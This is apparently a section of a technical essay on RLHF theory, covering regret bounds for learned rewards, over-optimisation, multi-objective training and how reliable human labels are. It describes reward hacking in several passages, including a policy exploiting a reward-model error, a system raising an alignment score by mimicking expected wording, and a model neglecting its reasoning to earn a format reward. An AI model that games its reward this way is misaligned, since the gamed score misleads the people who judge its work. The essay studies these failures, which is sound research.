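Suppose the reference policy gives a flawed answer with a true reward of 0 once in 10,000 times, and otherwise gives ordinary answers with a true reward of 1. The reward model scores the ordinary answers correctly but gives the flawed answer a score of 2. Its average error on the reference policy's answers is 0.0002. At $\beta = 1$, the trained policy still gives the flawed answer less than once in 3,000 times. At $\beta = 0.1$, training multiplies the odds of the flawed answer by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. The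 policy then gives it 69% of the time, and the average true reward falls from nearly 1 to 0.31.

When one answer scores one unit higher than another, training multiplies its odds relative to the other by $e^{1/\beta}$, whether or not the higher score is deserved, so this factor in the bounds is more than an artefact of loose proofs.

A standard argument gives the general relation. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average absolute error of the learned reward on the reference policy's answers, and suppose that both rewards lie between 0 and $B$. The best policy for either reward, $\pi^*$ for the true one and $\hat\pi$ for the learned one, gives no answer more than $e^{B/\beta}$ times its reference probability. The average error on either policy's answers is therefore at most $e^{B/\beta}\varepsilon$. The learned reward can overrate $\hat\pi$ by that much and underrate $\pi^*$ by that much, so

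$$V(\pi^*) - V(\hat\pi) \;\le\; 2e^{B/\beta}\varepsilon.$$

A small enough error ensures a small gap. But with $B = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 requires an average error of about two in a million, and confirming such a small error would take over a million test answers.

The offline regret bounds account for this danger in their coverage terms. If a linear reward is accurate on almost all stored pairs but badly wrong on a rare kind of answer, then few of those pairs vary in the features that distinguish that kind of answer. This poor coverage makes the bound larger, which at least gives the developer a warning. A neural network whose features change during training can make the same kind of error, but it has no fixed set of features to provide a comparable warning.

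Two lines of theory aim to close this gap. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) studies networks that must learn the relevant feature, in a simplified setting where the reward is a nonlinear function of a single combination of normally distributed inputs. It evaluates a fitted reward by the true reward of the resulting policy, not by its prediction error. Its regret bounds depend on the shape of the reward near its maximum, because training moves the policy toward that region and errors there matter most.

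*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives more weight to stored comparisons that resemble the current policy's answers. In its analysis of ordinary reward modelling, one label among $n$ can change the average loss by at most $C/n$, where $C$ is the largest possible loss. For rewards between −5 and 5, $C$ is about 10, so one label among 10,000 can shift the average by at most 0.001. If the correction gives one comparison a weight of 1,000, that limit rises to 1. Reweighting can therefore help only when the stored answers overlap with the new ones.

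### Over-optimisation with one reward and with several

When training pushes a policy further from the reference policy, the learned reward can keep rising while the true reward levels off and then falls, which researchers call over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues found in 2023 that the true reward first grows roughly as the square root of the KL divergence and later declines. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting, in which a model does worse on held-out examples of the same task. An over-optimised policy gets better at earning the learned reward, so testing the reward model on fresh pairs from the old distribution can miss the problem.

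Better or more recently trained reward models help less than one might expect. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows over-optimisation, but that the benefit shrinks with each repetition. It also reports that, on validation tests, reward models that reason before giving a score consistently beat those that give only an answer, but that they often do worse when developers use them to train a policy.

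According to the survey, quality is structurally guaranteed to decline whenever training optimises a compressed objective. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a counterexample. If the learned reward equals the true reward plus a constant, it is wrong everywhere but still ranks all answers correctly, so picking the highest-scoring of several answers does no harm. Decline depends on whether the errors favour the answers that optimisation selects. The counterexample seems to rule out a universal guarantee, though a real reward model's errors are rarely constant. With several objectives, even a constant error in one reward can change the trade-off under the minimum rule.

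The measurements by Gao and by Aouad and colleagues concern a single reward. For several rewards, *COPO* (2025) describes a related failure in mathematical training, where the model receives one reward for the correct format and another for the correct answer. Format is easier to learn, so the model quickly produces well-formatted text and neglects its reasoning. The training method learns by comparing answers within a group, so it learns nothing once all of them earn the same reward. An algorithm that shifts weight to the lagging objective would partly counter this neglect. It would not help if every answer in the group were wrong, because they would all still earn the same reward for correctness. The theorems exclude this problem by assuming that training finds the best policy for each set of weights.

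Separate measures can also reveal an exploit that a single score would hide. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* reports a 2026 case in which a changed prompt raised a system's rationale-alignment score from 23.1% to 80.0%. The system had learned to mimic the expected wording, and its precision in identifying defects did not improve.

### How reliable separate labels are

The argument so far has taken the labellers' rewards as the standard. The case for per-objective comparisons also assumes that people judge one quality more reliably than overall merit. Dai and colleagues provide direct evidence for this from their data, in which crowdworkers agreed on 69.00% of helpfulness labels and 66.53% of safety labels, but only 61.65% of overall preferences. When inspectors checked a tenth of the labels, they approved at least 90% of the separate helpfulness and safety labels and fewer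 than 80% of the overall ones.

The cost of a label determines whether this improvement saves money. Suppose all pairs are equally difficult and labellers err independently. If two labellers agree with probability $A$, the information in one label about which answer most people prefer is roughly proportional to $2A-1$. This is 0.38 for helpfulness, 0.33 for safety and 0.23 for overall preference. A label for a single objective is then worth about 1.4 to 1.6 overall labels, but each pair needs two of them. Better agreement alone therefore doesn't justify the cost of the second question unless most of the cost comes from reading the answers. The stronger reason to ask both questions is that an overall label does not record how the two objectives conflict.

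The labelling process can matter more than the number of questions. *BeaverTails* first asked workers to assess safety and rank both helpfulness and harmlessness in one pass, but disagreements about harmlessness made much of the ranking data unusable. After it split the work into two stages and improved its procedures, agreement rose within two months from 60–70% to 88–92%. That gain is several times the difference between separate and overall labels in Dai and colleagues' study.

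Some narrow qualities are harder to judge than broad ones. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), a dataset from NVIDIA, people rated answers on five attributes. The table shows how well they agreed, measured by weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Stage | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 0.465 | 0.472 | 0.169 | 0.293 | 0.342 |
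| After improvements | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.387 | 0.416 | 0.536 |
| After selecting annotators | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.548 |

Helpfulness is close to an overall judgement here, since the guidelines for the earlier dataset, *HelpSteer* (2023), define it as how useful and helpful the overall response is. People agreed on it far more than on coherence or complexity, so a narrower question is not always easier. Kappa tends to be low when nearly all answers deserve the same rating, which may partly explain the low agreement on coherence. The last row overstates reliability because the dataset's creators kept only the three most similar of up to five ratings for each answer.

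These are ratings, and comparisons may behave differently. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) bears on the theory's weights. It asked people which qualities they valued in general, how well each model did on them and how much each quality influenced their choice. The qualities people said they valued did not correlate strongly with their reasons for choosing. For several qualities, people who rated a model highly also tended to say that the quality strongly influenced their choice, but this link was much weaker for safety. A developer may therefore get different weights by asking people for them than by inferring them from choices.

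People's judgement of one quality can also affect their judgement of another. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) had one set of annotators check answers for specific errors and another rate overall quality. Factual errors had too little effect on the overall ratings, and there was preliminary evidence that training on such ratings makes a model disproportionately assertive. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026), people ranked generated images higher when the faces were more attractive. The bias was smaller when they were asked about image fidelity than about aesthetic preference. A precise question therefore reduces the effect, at least for images, but may not remove it.

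Spill-over changes the trade-off even if every reward fits the labels perfectly. Suppose policy A has a reward of 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for harmlessness, policy B has the reverse, and labellers who judge harmlessness unconsciously add a quarter of an answer's helpfulness. B's lead on harmlessness then appears to be 0.6 instead of 0.8. With equal weights, A scores higher when the two should tie, and the weight on helpfulness has to drop from 50% to 43% to restore the tie. More labels would not correct this, because it is the kind of persistent bias that does not average out in Shi and colleagues' bound.

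Learned models add further errors. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested preference models on pairs of answers that isolate one superficial feature, and the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. These pairs target known weaknesses, so the figure is not a general error rate, but optimisation exploits the same weaknesses. *SHARD* (2026) checked an AI judge's comparisons against those of three crowdworkers on 50 prompts. The judge matched the human majority on helpfulness in 76% of cases, and the workers agreed moderately with one another (kappa 0.48). If such a judge supplies the labels, the guarantees apply to its preferences, which may differ from people's in some systematic ways.

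### Developers' methods and the value of theory

Developers collected separate labels for different objectives before most of these theorems existed. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes one dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, the latter collected through red teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful answers. It also discusses the tension between the two aims during training and describes repeatedly updating models with new human feedback. NVIDIA's datasets label five attributes. By 2025, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes, training after the initial phase also used rewards based on checks a program can run, such as whether an answer is correct, so human comparisons were only one source of feedback.

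None of these accounts gives a regret guarantee for the algorithm that trained the model, and they don't establish which algorithms the largest developers use in 2026. Safe RLHF, the constrained method from Dai and colleagues, is the method most closely linked to the theory, but Li and colleagues point out that it has no convergence guarantee for its last policy.

A defender of the theory can reply that a bound can guide design by showing which quantities determine the error, even if it does not predict the number of labels needed. On this view, the main lessons hold regardless of the size of the bound's constants. They are to keep the labels separate, to cover every objective, and to avoid pooling groups or unreliable labellers without adjustment.

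Experiments support the first lesson, but the evidence is confounded. In *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), models trained on separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness did significantly better on both than models trained on a single preference. But the first group used Safe RLHF, which adds an explicit constraint, while the second used ordinary training on one reward. The advantage could come from the labels, the constraint or both. A cleaner test would combine the separate labels into one fixed weighted reward and train on it with the ordinary algorithm.

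Zhang and colleagues used their regret bound to design a new method. The bound grows with the conflict between objectives, so they learned several basis policies and sent each trajectory to the policy that best suits its weights. The method beat the strongest baseline by 4.3% on a robotics benchmark. Their measure of how hard it is to explore all policies at once also fell from 1.3 with a single policy to 0.2 with several.

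However, the bound assumes that mixtures of the basis policies reproduce the best policies exactly, and in the experiments they did so only approximately. In a small tabular problem, the average error fell from 0.186 with three basis policies to 0.00015 with 21. For a simulated hopping robot, the error was still 0.231 with 15 basis policies. The improvement therefore supports the design, but only indirectly supports the bound that inspired it.

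The defence seems right for advice that follows from the structure of the problem. If no stored pair contains a dangerous drug interaction, the learner cannot discover how much people object to it, whatever the constants in the bound. The second lesson would therefore hold even if every published bound were far too large. Similarly, pooling two groups with opposite preferences can erase the difference between three alternatives, however many labels the developer buys.

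The defence is weaker when the advice depends on comparing rates, because exponential constants can outweigh a better rate for any realistic number of comparisons. To choose between two algorithms, or to decide when to stop training, a developer can have people compare the trained policy's answers with the reference policy's on each objective. A thousand fresh, independent comparisons are enough to estimate each win rate to within about 3 percentage points. This test makes no assumptions about features, reward ranges or exploration, but its results will reflect any errors that the labellers share.
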